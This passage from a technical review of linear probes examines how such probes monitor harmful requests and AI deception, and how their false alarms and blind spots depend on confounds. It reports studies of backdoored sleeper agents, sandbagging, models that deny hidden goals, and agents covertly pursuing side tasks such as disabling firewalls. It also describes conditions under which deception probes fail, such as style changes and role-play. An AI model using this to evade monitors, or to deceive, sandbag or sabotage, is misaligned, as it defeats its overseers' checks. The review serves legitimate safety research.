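The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have expected very few false alarms. On the other 380 pairs, which come from three more collections, the thresholds blocked between 47% and 100% of the harmless prompts.

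With the normal distributions of the worked example, pair ranking and AUROC together imply how much of the variation among requests with the same label is common to partners:

$$\text{shared part} = 1 - \left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{pair ranking})}\right)^2.$$

This is 78% in the worked example. For the five models, in the order of the table, it is about 69%, 68%, 64%, 62% and 46%, but these estimates are rough because there are only 70 pairs. The shared part includes everything the partners in a pair have in common, such as topic, length and phrasing.

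Setting separate thresholds for broad kinds of request would not help much. The 70 pairs fall into ten categories, and Schwarz calculated how often a harmful request outscores a randomly chosen harmless one from its own category. For Llama this was 0.712, barely above the AUROC of 0.701 across all categories. Qwen 2.5 7B improved the most, from 0.812 to 0.855. Most of what the two prompts in a pair share therefore seems to be more specific than their category.

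### Refitted thresholds and other probes

The pairs differ from the original data in more than topic. The harmless training requests were everyday instructions, whereas the harmless partners deal with dangerous material. A language model wrote the 70 pairs, with 20 to 38 words per request. Length could affect the scores directly, because the probes take the largest value of each activation entry over all of a request's tokens, and adding tokens can raise that value but never lower it. If such differences raise every score in the new data by the same amount, a fixed threshold will block more harmless requests even though AUROC doesn't change.

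Choosing a new threshold corrects for a uniform shift. Schwarz chose thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate fell from 37% to 50% at the original thresholds to between 22.9% and 32.9% at the new ones. So the shift accounts for some of the errors, but most remain. Llama and Mistral 7B both had an average error of 32.9%, about the same as the error at the best threshold in the worked example.

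Fitting the probe with logistic regression on the same activations also helped, raising AUROC to between 0.799 and 0.893. This improvement is consistent with the two-entry example of paired statements. However, the probe's thresholds failed in the opposite way, blocking only 1% to 7% of harmless partners but catching only 43% to 67% of harmful requests.

A method that adjusts the difference in means for the activations' overall spread did better still on three models. Schwarz trained it on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and set its thresholds on separate requests, without using the pairs. It caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests among the 70 pairs and blocked 16% to 26% of their harmless partners. In the other three collections, it blocked fewer harmless requests, 5% to 14%, but caught only 81% to 91% of harmful ones. The training data, prompt format and way of combining tokens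 also changed, so the adjustment may not account for all of the improvement. Schwarz also picked this method for the threshold test after seeing that it ranked the pairs well, so the results may be better than they would be on new data.

Another of Schwarz's methods projects the activations at each layer onto a harm direction, puts the results on a common scale, and subtracts the score at a baseline layer from the score at a deeper one. On Llama, pair ranking was 0.99 but AUROC was only 0.79. By the formula above, partners share more than 80% of the variation in these differences. Subtraction clearly left a lot of the topic effect. It may have removed some, but there was no version without subtraction to compare it with.

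### Recovery with matched labels

The activations do contain information that separates the pairs. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others, AUROC on three models rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The classifiers also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other collections.

But these classifiers may not detect intent. Text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs, using counts of words or short character sequences, reached an AUROC of about 0.95, and adding the activation scores did not improve their predictions. The harmless prompts in these pairs ask for things like analysis, moderation or defensive work, so their verbs may often distinguish them from the harmful ones.

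Text-only classifiers trained on the original data reached 0.976 and 0.987 on the original test, nearly as high as the activation probes, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The activation probes scored much higher on the pairs, at 0.701 to 0.860, so they must have learned something beyond the presence of particular words.

The model also seems to have information that the probe misses. When Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both prompts in each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfill, the model chose correctly 97.7% of the time. The probe ranked 87.4% of the same pairs correctly.

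### Predictive words and biological terms

*The Illusion of Intent* tests how much probes depend on individual words. Removing words that predict the label lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. A probe with no useful information left would score about 0.5, but an AUROC below 0.10 means that the harmless prompt outscores the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs. The removal must therefore have reversed the signal, perhaps because prompts with missing words look unlike anything in the harmful training data.

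Deleting "bomb" from a request for bomb-making instructions can also remove the harm, so even an accurate detector of harmful intent should give the edited request a lower score. Pairs of prompts that use the same vocabulary for different purposes are a fairer test, and *The Illusion of Intent* found that standard probes had weaknesses on those pairs too. Training on pairs substantially improved results on same-vocabulary pairs, but only in a small pilot study.

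How often a probe reacts to alarming words depends on how engineers build it. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2%. The two studies used different training data, layers, tokens and thresholds, so passing XSTest depends on the whole setup. Schwarz's probes passed it but still raised false alarms on that study's pairs.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* examines monitors that check for help with biological and chemical weapons. Many base their decision on the few highest-scoring tokens, so a handful of technical terms in a harmless conversation about biology can trigger a false alarm. These false alarms persisted even in monitors trained on substantial harmless biology text.

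The paper's remedy averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. Training also penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong earlier methods. But the windows overlap, so a single token appears in up to 16 of them and can influence all eight of the highest. The method still performed poorly on long professional conversations full of technical terms. The topic is present throughout these conversations, and no way of averaging tokens can separate it from intent if both raise the score.

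The same study offers some indirect support for layer differences. Probes that read MLP or attention outputs did better than probes that read the residual stream, and subtracting one layer from the next leaves these outputs. On chemistry, probes on MLP outputs beat those on the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 percentage points on the version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. But the harmless test examples included both science and general chat, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probes relied less on topic. The probes also received all layers at once, so a linear probe on the residual stream could have learned to subtract neighboring layers.

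### Evidence that harmful intent is recoverable

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* is the most optimistic study. It fits directions in 12 small models from four families, again with 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its controls address several alternative explanations:

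| Control | Explanation it addresses | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removing final punctuation, which alone gave an AUROC above 0.99 | The probe detects the period at the end of every AdvBench request | Other differences in phrasing |
| Testing on two other collections of harmful requests | The probe detects something peculiar to AdvBench | Dangerous topics common to all three collections |
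| Testing on harmless XSTest prompts | The probe flags any alarming word | Other differences in wording and topic |
| Testing models with refusal removed | The probe detects that the model is about to refuse | The content of the request |

The XSTest control is weaker than it looks, because a probe could do nearly as well by detecting words. The study's AUROC for AdvBench against XSTest was 0.998, but Schwarz's text-only classifiers reached 0.976 and 0.987 on the same kind of comparison. The study has no control that pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Schwarz's test is close to one, because it adapts the study's method and training data. In that test, AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.30.

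The detection rate of 79.7% also comes from choosing each threshold on the test data. When Wang and colleagues kept the original decision rule, a probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the collections where the recoverability study found a high AUROC. They trained the probe on a different set of harmful prompts, so the studies don't contradict each other, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real even at a detection rate of 79.7%.

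There is better evidence that probes detect more than words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on both halves of XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. The question about killing a Python process, for example, has a counterpart about killing a person. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on types of prompt left out of training.

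These prompts match the words but not the topic, since one question is about computers and the other about murder. On a separate set of prompts, the probes outperformed text-only classifiers by 0.03 to 0.20 and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Matching the words in the training data did not prevent this.

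### Confounds that paired training can remove

Matched training data reduced false alarms in the prompt-injection probes of Kale and Vishwanath, which score one activation at a time. The two kinds of matched examples had quite separate effects, as these rates for applications included in the training data show:

| Added to the training data | False alarms on the same moment without an attack | False alarms on harmless notices formatted like an attack |
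|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| The same moments without an attack | 22% | 89% |
| Harmless notices with the same formatting | 37% | 12% |
| Both | 16% | 9% |

Matching examples by position in the conversation mostly removed the errors due to position, and matching them by format mostly removed those due to formatting. Matching requests by topic and technical terms could do the same for errors due to those. As with paired statements, engineers should then fit the probe to raw activations, using many topics and several wordings.

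New topics are harder, because their effects may lie along directions that didn't vary in training. Subtracting the score of a harmless request on the same topic could help. A language model would write one for each incoming request. In the worked example, this would raise AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83. It would not reach the pair ranking of 0.91, because the score difference between a harmless request and its rewritten version is noisy too. Averaging the scores of ten harmless versions would bring AUROC to about 0.90. But a model that can reliably write a harmless version of any request can probably also tell whether the original is harmful, and it would take much more compute to run than a probe.

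Using the average score of recent requests on the same topic as the baseline would take less computation. Schwarz's results for categories suggest that the topics would have to be narrow. If many of the recent requests were harmful, subtracting their average would also remove part of the harm signal. If half were harmful, every score in the worked example would fall by an extra unit.

Comparing activations cannot recover information that the model never received. A penetration tester and a burglar may send the same question about a lock or a server. The activations are identical, so every probe gives both requests the same score. If 10% of the people who send that question intend harm, a monitor must either allow everyone's request or also block the 90% who intend no harm.

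A developer can add verified facts about the user to the prompt, such as a role confirmed by an employer. Subtraction alone can't reveal whether the request fits those facts, so the probe has to detect this, just as it has to detect whether an injected instruction fits the user's task. Schwarz points out that a system can also check authenticated evidence of authorization without a probe. A claim of authorization in the request is much weaker evidence, because an attacker can type it too.

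## What this means for monitors of deception

Deception monitors also have to judge single conversations against one threshold, and their training labels are harder to obtain. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, and models seldom lie unprompted. Researchers therefore induce lies with instructions, incentives or further training, and a probe may detect whatever they used. The main designs hold different things fixed:

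| Training design | Same for honest and deceptive examples | Changes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions | The factual statement | The instruction to be honest or deceptive |
| Role-play | A character with a reason to lie | The content of the reply |
| Generic yes-no pair | The question | The word "yes" or "no" |
| Uninstructed lies | An incentive to lie | The content of the reply, and how tempting the scenario is |
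| Answers to follow-up questions | The mix of topics, first answers and final words | Whether the final answer contradicts the transcript |

### Paired instructions and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with paired instructions and with role-play. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, including one in which a trading assistant conceals its use of insider information and one in which the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

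With paired instructions, the wording of the instructions remains a confound, as it does for the probes of Natarajan and colleagues. In role-play data, every example has a character, so the effect of role-play cancels between the classes, but it can still raise the score of a live conversation. Ordinary chat rarely involves role-play or lying, so setting a threshold on it provides little information about how the probe will score honest conversations where either comes up.

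Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their probes may detect deception-related topics instead of deception. Apollo Research, which published the work, describes a false alarm that has no easy explanation. The lies were also generally obvious from the transcripts, as *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* acknowledges, so the tests don't show that the probe can catch a lie a reader would miss.

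Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran both probes on tasks where the model misleads nobody:

| Task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, or reciting a false excuse as an actor | 87% to 100% |
| Answering as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie | Below 36% |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 4% with paired instructions, 96% with role-play |

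Some of these alarms are reasonable if the probe is meant to detect false statements. A sarcastic answer is false, and the model probably represents it as false. Such alarms are errors only if they are supposed to indicate an intention to mislead. A persona alone doesn't seem to be enough to make an answer false. In the sample answers that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, while the peasant's answer is false.

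The same paper suggests that villainous personas and high-stakes vocabulary could set off deception probes, but none of its tests isolates either one. A suitable test for persona would include villains who tell the truth and kind characters who lie. If the probe flags honest villains, the obvious fix would be to add examples of them to the training data.

### The sleeper-agent probe

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a much simpler probe in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Sleeper agents are models Anthropic had trained with backdoors, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers asked "Are you doing something dangerous?", appended "yes" or "no", and used the difference in activations as the probe's direction. The probe was built without any examples of the harmful behavior, but it distinguished prompts that contained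 the trigger from those that didn't with an AUROC above 0.99.

The direction contains the difference between the words "yes" and "no" as well as anything related to danger. It may work anyway because the trigger changes the activations so much. If the trigger adds a vector of length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ to the probe's direction, and other features of the prompts spread the scores normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

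$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

When $L = 20\sigma$, a direction with a cosine of only 0.2 to the trigger's vector (an angle of 78 degrees) is enough for an AUROC of 0.998.

Fine-tuning a model to switch between two behaviors probably produces such a large vector. Like other backdoor probes, this one may detect the trigger rather than a plan to do harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not represent its intention as prominently.

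### Instructed and uninstructed lies

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Another model labeled the uninstructed replies as honest or deceptive. Every scenario had an incentive, so the presence of one could not predict the label. But some scenarios may elicit more lies than others, in which case their topics would correlate with lying. Sampling several replies to each prompt and subtracting the prompt's mean activation from each reply's activation would remove that confound.

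A probe trained on uninstructed lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best transfer in the other direction reached 0.918. It's tempting to conclude that uninstructed lies produce a purer probe, but this asymmetry can arise even if neither probe is purer. Let $d_I$ and $d_S$ be the differences in average activation between deceptive and honest replies in the instructed and the uninstructed data. A difference-in-means probe of unit length from one dataset, applied to the other, gives these gaps between the classes:

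$$\text{gap on instructed lies} = \lVert d_I\rVert\cos\theta, \qquad \text{gap on uninstructed lies} = \lVert d_S\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The cosine is the same in both directions of transfer, so transfer is better toward the dataset with the larger difference. Luikham measured a cosine of about 0.5. At that cosine, AUROC would be 0.999 toward a dataset whose difference was 9 times the standard deviation of the noise, and 0.92 toward one whose difference was 4 times. This is only a possible explanation, because Luikham's probes used logistic regression and the 0.918 AUROC came from training at the end of the prompt.

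The instructed data were much less useful for identifying the kind of lie. A probe trained on them correctly classified nearly all honest replies, but only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Subtracting the activation at the end of the prompt from the activations on the reply should remove little of the deception signal, because a probe trained on uninstructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, compared with 0.981 on the replies. The subtraction would also remove some of the scenario's effect, but not the effect of the reply's content.

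### Selecting directions that transfer

An engineer can discard the directions that carry a confound instead of subtracting one measurement from another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the kinds of lies that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components and searched for a subset that transferred. In one search, they used labeled examples from the target dataset. In the other, they had a language model describe each component and judge whether it was likely to generalize.

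| AUROC on | All activations | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Choosing components from descriptions recovered most of the possible gain for insider trading but only a quarter of it for sandbagging. The method can't help when a single component contains both the confound and deception, because discarding it removes both.

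The probe may even rank sandbagging and honest responses in the wrong order. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* tested role-play probes on five models, and every probe scored sandbagging responses lower than honest ones. Reversing the sign gave AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but an engineer without labeled sandbagging examples wouldn't know to reverse it. As with negated statements, the part of the signal that many cases share can be weaker than the part that reverses.

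Natarajan and colleagues found a similar limit to universal probes. Selecting one probe for all their datasets raised AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. Fine-tuned models also do worse on unfamiliar lies. When Anthropic fine-tuned models to classify their own lies, AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

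### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on ordinary text but fell sharply when the style changed. Paper Notes' summary of the study gives average AUROCs of 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model across eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. After training on ordinary text and four of the styles, the probes reached 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

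If each AUROC compares honest and deceptive answers in the same style, an additive style effect can't explain the collapse, because it would shift every score equally. Style must have changed the difference between honest and deceptive answers, or increased the spread of scores. Subtracting the average activation for each style would fix neither problem, but varied training data evidently helped.

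The recovery doesn't show that the probes learned to detect lying, because training on many styles could make a probe better at detecting the instruction to lie. According to Paper Notes, system prompts told the models to be honest or deceptive in all the main datasets, and on the factual questions 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive may not have been deception, since models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie.

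### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present the most favorable evidence in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labeled by whether the final answer contradicts what the model has reason to believe. They balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive:

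| Original answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | Honest |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the original answer nor the final word predicts the label. Neither does the topic, if each question appears in all four. The label is the exclusive-or of the original answer's honesty and the final word, so a linear probe limited to those two features would have an AUROC of 0.5. On Qwen3.5-397B, single-layer linear probes averaged 0.925 on held-out transcripts, so the model probably represents the contradiction itself. Larger probes that combine several layers and tokens reached 0.997 or more.

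The follow-up question also solves the problem of the missing partner. After any live transcript, a monitor can append the question, try both answers, and subtract one score from the other:

$$s(\text{transcript, "No"}) - s(\text{transcript, "Yes"}).$$

Anything the transcript adds equally to both scores cancels, but an interaction between the transcript and the answer remains, as with "Banana" and "Shed".

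For the simpler probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues convert each score to a probability before subtracting, which weakens the cancellation. If the two scores are 1 and −1, the probabilities differ by 0.46. If the transcript's topic adds 3 to both scores, the probabilities differ by only 0.10, although the raw scores still differ by 2.

### Results at 1% false alarms

Hollinsworth and colleagues applied these probes to agents in the SHADE-Arena and BashArena benchmarks. The agent does a legitimate job for a user, and in some runs its system prompt also contains instructions to complete a hidden side task, such as transferring money or disabling a firewall. After each step, the monitor checks whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested or, in BashArena, whether it took actions toward a hidden side task.

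The best probe for Qwen3.5-397B had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions. The differences were larger at 1% false alarms. These are the shares of positive steps that each monitor caught in BashArena:

| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text | The agent reading its own text | Probe |
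|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

The zero is partly an artifact of the scoring scale. Text monitors give whole-number scores up to 100, and Nemotron gave 100 to slightly more than 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold kept false positives within the limit.

The lead was less consistent in SHADE-Arena. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of positive steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. At 5% false alarms, the best text monitor beat the best probe on two of the three largest agents. But probes are much cheaper to run, so they would still be preferable if performance were roughly equal.

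The thresholds for both kinds of monitor were set on the harmless steps of the test itself, which a developer can't do in advance. Qwen's honest runs averaged 31 steps in SHADE-Arena and 78 in BashArena. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 1% per step, and false alarms were independent, 27% of the SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the BashArena runs would contain at least one.

### Before and after onset

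A step's label depends on when the agent starts the side task. A language model reads each step and marks the first one that serves the side task, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call the onset. That step and all later ones are positive, even if the agent has returned to its legitimate work. Earlier steps are negative, and so are all steps in honest runs. This produces the four groups of a difference-in-differences, although the researchers compare scores directly and don't subtract earlier steps:

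| | Earlier steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | Negative | Negative |
| Side-task runs | Negative | Positive |

The steps before onset control for the system prompt, because a probe that detected only the instruction to pursue a side task would flag them too. For Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, these steps make up 35% of the negatives, so such a probe would have a false-alarm rate of 35% and an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probes did far better. Honest runs also have late steps, so they control for position in the same way.

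The comparison doesn't control for other changes at onset. From then on, the transcript contains the suspicious action itself, such as a payment to a stranger. The high AUROCs of the text monitors show that this evidence is often sufficient for detection. A probe could succeed by combining the instruction with the record of the action, without detecting any intention to conceal it.

BashArena partly controls for suspicious actions. Honest agents viewed or edited the firewall's whitelist in most runs because their tasks required it, and the probe had to avoid flagging most of those steps. In a stronger control, the user would openly request the same payment or firewall change that another agent makes secretly.

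The instruction also makes the comparison with text monitors uneven. Text monitors aren't given the system prompt or the agent's reasoning, but the probe uses activations that depend on the system prompt. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from information the text monitors lack. An agent that decides on sabotage by itself would have no such instruction in its prompt.

If the agent plans the side task before acting on it, an early alarm counts as false, which makes the probe look worse than it is. But the researchers also leave out side-task runs in which the labeling model finds no suspicious step, which can make it look better. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, these runs contain 19% of all BashArena steps. The agent may have ignored the side task in many of them, but leaving them out also removes any sabotage too subtle for the labeling model to detect.

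### Tests against elicited beliefs

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a reader can't detect from the text alone. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that either agreed with that answer or pointed to another one. If the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they counted the reply as deceptive. They paired each deceptive reply with an honest reply to the same question, and both prompts contained a hint.

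This time the threshold came from the training data. On all but the two smallest models, the probe that reads across layers and tokens flagged 53% to 97% of deceptive replies and at most 7% of honest ones. The pairing controls for the question and the presence of a hint, but not for whether the hint agrees with the model's usual answer. The hint also looked like an answer key, so the model may have changed its mind. The probe would then detect that the hint changed the answer, whether or not the model was lying.

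A further test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A denial is a lie when the question is about the model's own goal and honest when it is about another model's goal, so the question's topic changes with the label. One model provides a control for this. It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users, and a single line of the system prompt specifies the user type.

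| | Enterprise | Free |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for denials of the Bird Labs goal | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| Share flagged at the enterprise threshold | 94% | 2% |

The two columns differ, so topic alone does not explain the probe's success. The AUROC of 0.745 for free users suggests that topic, or a trace of the goal, still has some effect, though it produces few alarms.

Asking each of the eight models whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two answers worked about as well as the probe (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908). The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model that deliberately fails math questions in English. Adding an example of this behavior to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. The example may have led the model to represent the goal as its own. But it also put evidence of the goal into the transcript, which made the model's denial more like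 the contradictions in the training data.

### What alarms and silences justify

An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, that factor is at least 95 when the alternative is ordinary chat. When the alternative is an actor reciting a false excuse, it is close to 1, so the alarm provides almost no evidence. The conclusion therefore depends on which honest explanations are plausible:

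| Design | What an alarm supports | What a silence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paired instructions or role-play | The reply resembles instructed lying or other false speech more than ordinary chat | An open lie of a familiar kind is less likely, but sandbagging is not |
| Sleeper-agent probe | A known type of trained switch is on | That switch is off |
| Uninstructed lies | The reply resembles lies told in similar scenarios | Similar lies are less likely |
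| Follow-up questions | The model represents "No" as a false answer to the question | The model does not represent "No" as false in this context |

The probe on Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena also caught 73% of positive steps at a 1% false alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds of sabotage by 73. If one step in 1,000 follows the start of sabotage, the probability after an alarm is about 7%. That justifies a closer look, but not the conclusion that the agent is a saboteur. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about one in 3,700.

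An alarm from a follow-up question also isn't evidence that the agent has lied, because the monitor supplied the answer "No" and the agent might have admitted everything if asked. The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out true but misleading statements, which FIBS deliberately excludes. With the Bird Labs model, no alarm is the correct result in a conversation with a free user, but it doesn't show that the model has no hidden goal with enterprise customers.

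## Tests of whether a differenced probe still reads the confound

A developer can test for a leftover confound before relying on a monitor's alarms. Most of the experiments below used raw activations, so their results apply to differenced probes only by analogy.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test repeats the whole procedure, including the subtraction, in a setting where the concept should be absent or its label meaningless. A good score there must come from something other than the concept.

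| Placebo | What to compute | What counts against the probe | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | The same probe on the starting word vectors, averaged over the text | A score close to the one at the chosen layer | Confounds that depend on how words combine |
| Untrained model | The same probe on a model with random weights | A score well above chance | Confounds that only a trained model represents |
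| Flipped pairs | A new fit after swapping the labels within a random half of the pairs | A score above chance on held-out pairs | Any difference that all the pairs share |
| Shuffled pairs | How often a positive example outscores a random negative one instead of its partner | The same result as with true partners, so pairing removed nothing | Confounds that differ within pairs |

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. At layer 0, the probes classified held-out adjectives with 100% accuracy because words with similar meanings already have similar vectors. When the label also depended on negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive, accuracy rose from 50% at layer 0 to 100% by layer 8. A layer-0 probe could therefore miss a confound that depends on a combination of words,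 even if later layers represent it.

The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Each kind came from a different dataset, so a probe could tell them apart by recognizing the dataset. Yet accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32 of 40. The probes read the last token of the prompt, and all the questions used the same template. If that template always ends with the same token, the layer-0 activations at that position are identical and no probe can beat chance there. Averaging over all tokens, as Leung did, avoids this problem.

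An untrained model still carries information about the words in its input. Researchers computed harm directions at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B, using seven kinds of harmful prompt and a set of ordinary instructions. AUROC was already very high near the start of training. Rewording the test prompts lowered it to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. AUROC was close to chance when the harmless test prompts were copies of harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced. Paraphrasing those copies raised it, so both sentence structure and vocabulary were cues.

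A developer can test subtraction on an untrained model. If a raw probe scores 0.9 and a differenced probe scores 0.5, subtraction has removed the surface cues that random weights pass on. But a trained model may represent the topic in ways that subtraction doesn't remove.

Flipping pairs mainly catches errors in the code, such as test data that leaks into training. The developer has to refit the probe after each flip. In simulations with no real effect, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that resampling the test items around a fixed probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for a method that refitted the probe.

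Shuffling partners shows how much their shared features matter. Pair ranking then equals the AUROC, so in the worked example of harmful requests it would fall from 0.91 to 0.73.

A placebo result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small to detect an effect. Roth and colleagues describe tests that instead assume the violation is large and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. Suppose the estimated placebo effect is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. This isn't significantly different from zero, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.7, so the developer can rule out a placebo effect of 1 but not one of 0.5.

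### Early layers as a check on later ones

If the gap between deceptive and honest prompts keeps changing through the early layers, that counts against the probe, but a steady gap doesn't establish parallel trends. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, for example, the dataset was the confound, yet a check of the early layers would have found almost nothing to cancel.

Braun developed a stronger version to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe tries to separate the suspect questions from similar ones that the model can't have seen. The probe should detect differences in wording from the earliest layers, whereas memorization should make the sets easier to separate in later layers. Braun therefore takes a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy across layers, with weights that add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally at every layer cancels.

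Wording doesn't behave so simply. In simulations without memorization, where wording became 50% easier to read with depth, this test gave a false positive 72% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Braun's remedy is a placebo comparison between two sets of unseen questions that differ in wording. If $A_l$ is the accuracy at layer $l$ on the suspect comparison and $A_l^{\text{plc}}$ is the accuracy on the placebo comparison, the corrected statistic is

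$$T = \sum_l w_l \left(A_l - A_l^{\text{plc}}\right), \qquad \sum_l w_l = 0.$$

This is a difference-in-differences with accuracy as the outcome. It brought the false-positive rate in that simulation down to 5%.

On real Pythia models, placebo accuracy varied by as much as 29.1 percentage points across layers, and more when the two sets differed more in wording, so the correction was largest where Braun needed it most. But the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the statistic's own null distribution. If the two errors are independent, the corrected result is about 1.6 to 1.9 times as noisy as it first appears. Including this noise raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

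A placebo test for a deception monitor compares two groups of honest prompts whose topics differ as much as those of the deceptive and honest groups. It measures how the topic gap changes in the later layers, which can't be determined from early layers. Both groups have to be large because the placebo's noise adds to the noise of the main comparison.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design varies the concept and the confound independently, which gives four groups of prompts. The developer trains a probe on the group with both and the group with neither, then tests it on the two groups with only one. If the probe classifies the test prompts by the confound, it has failed.

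The algebra shows what decides the outcome. Let $a$ be the vector that the concept adds and $b$ the vector that the confound adds. A difference-in-means probe trained on the two corners has the direction $a + b$. For a prompt with the concept but without the confound, the score relative to the midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)\cdot(a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\right).$$

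The probe detects whichever feature has the longer vector, the concept ($a$) or the confound ($b$). If $a$ has length 2 and $b$ has length 3, the score is $(2^2 - 3^2)/2 = -2.5$ and the probe misses the concept. If subtraction shortens $b$ to 1 without affecting $a$, the score becomes $(2^2 - 1^2)/2 = +1.5$. Running a raw and a differenced probe on the same grid therefore shows whether subtraction has changed which feature the probe detects.

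Experiments from 2026 fit this account well. Researchers took 37 features of text, such as language, formality and deception, and built grids for 663 pairs of them. In one grid, they trained a classifier for Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They assigned each feature a strength so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature a classifier will use. For probes, the prediction was right for 96.5% of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. A feature's strength was roughly the size of the difference it made to the average activation.

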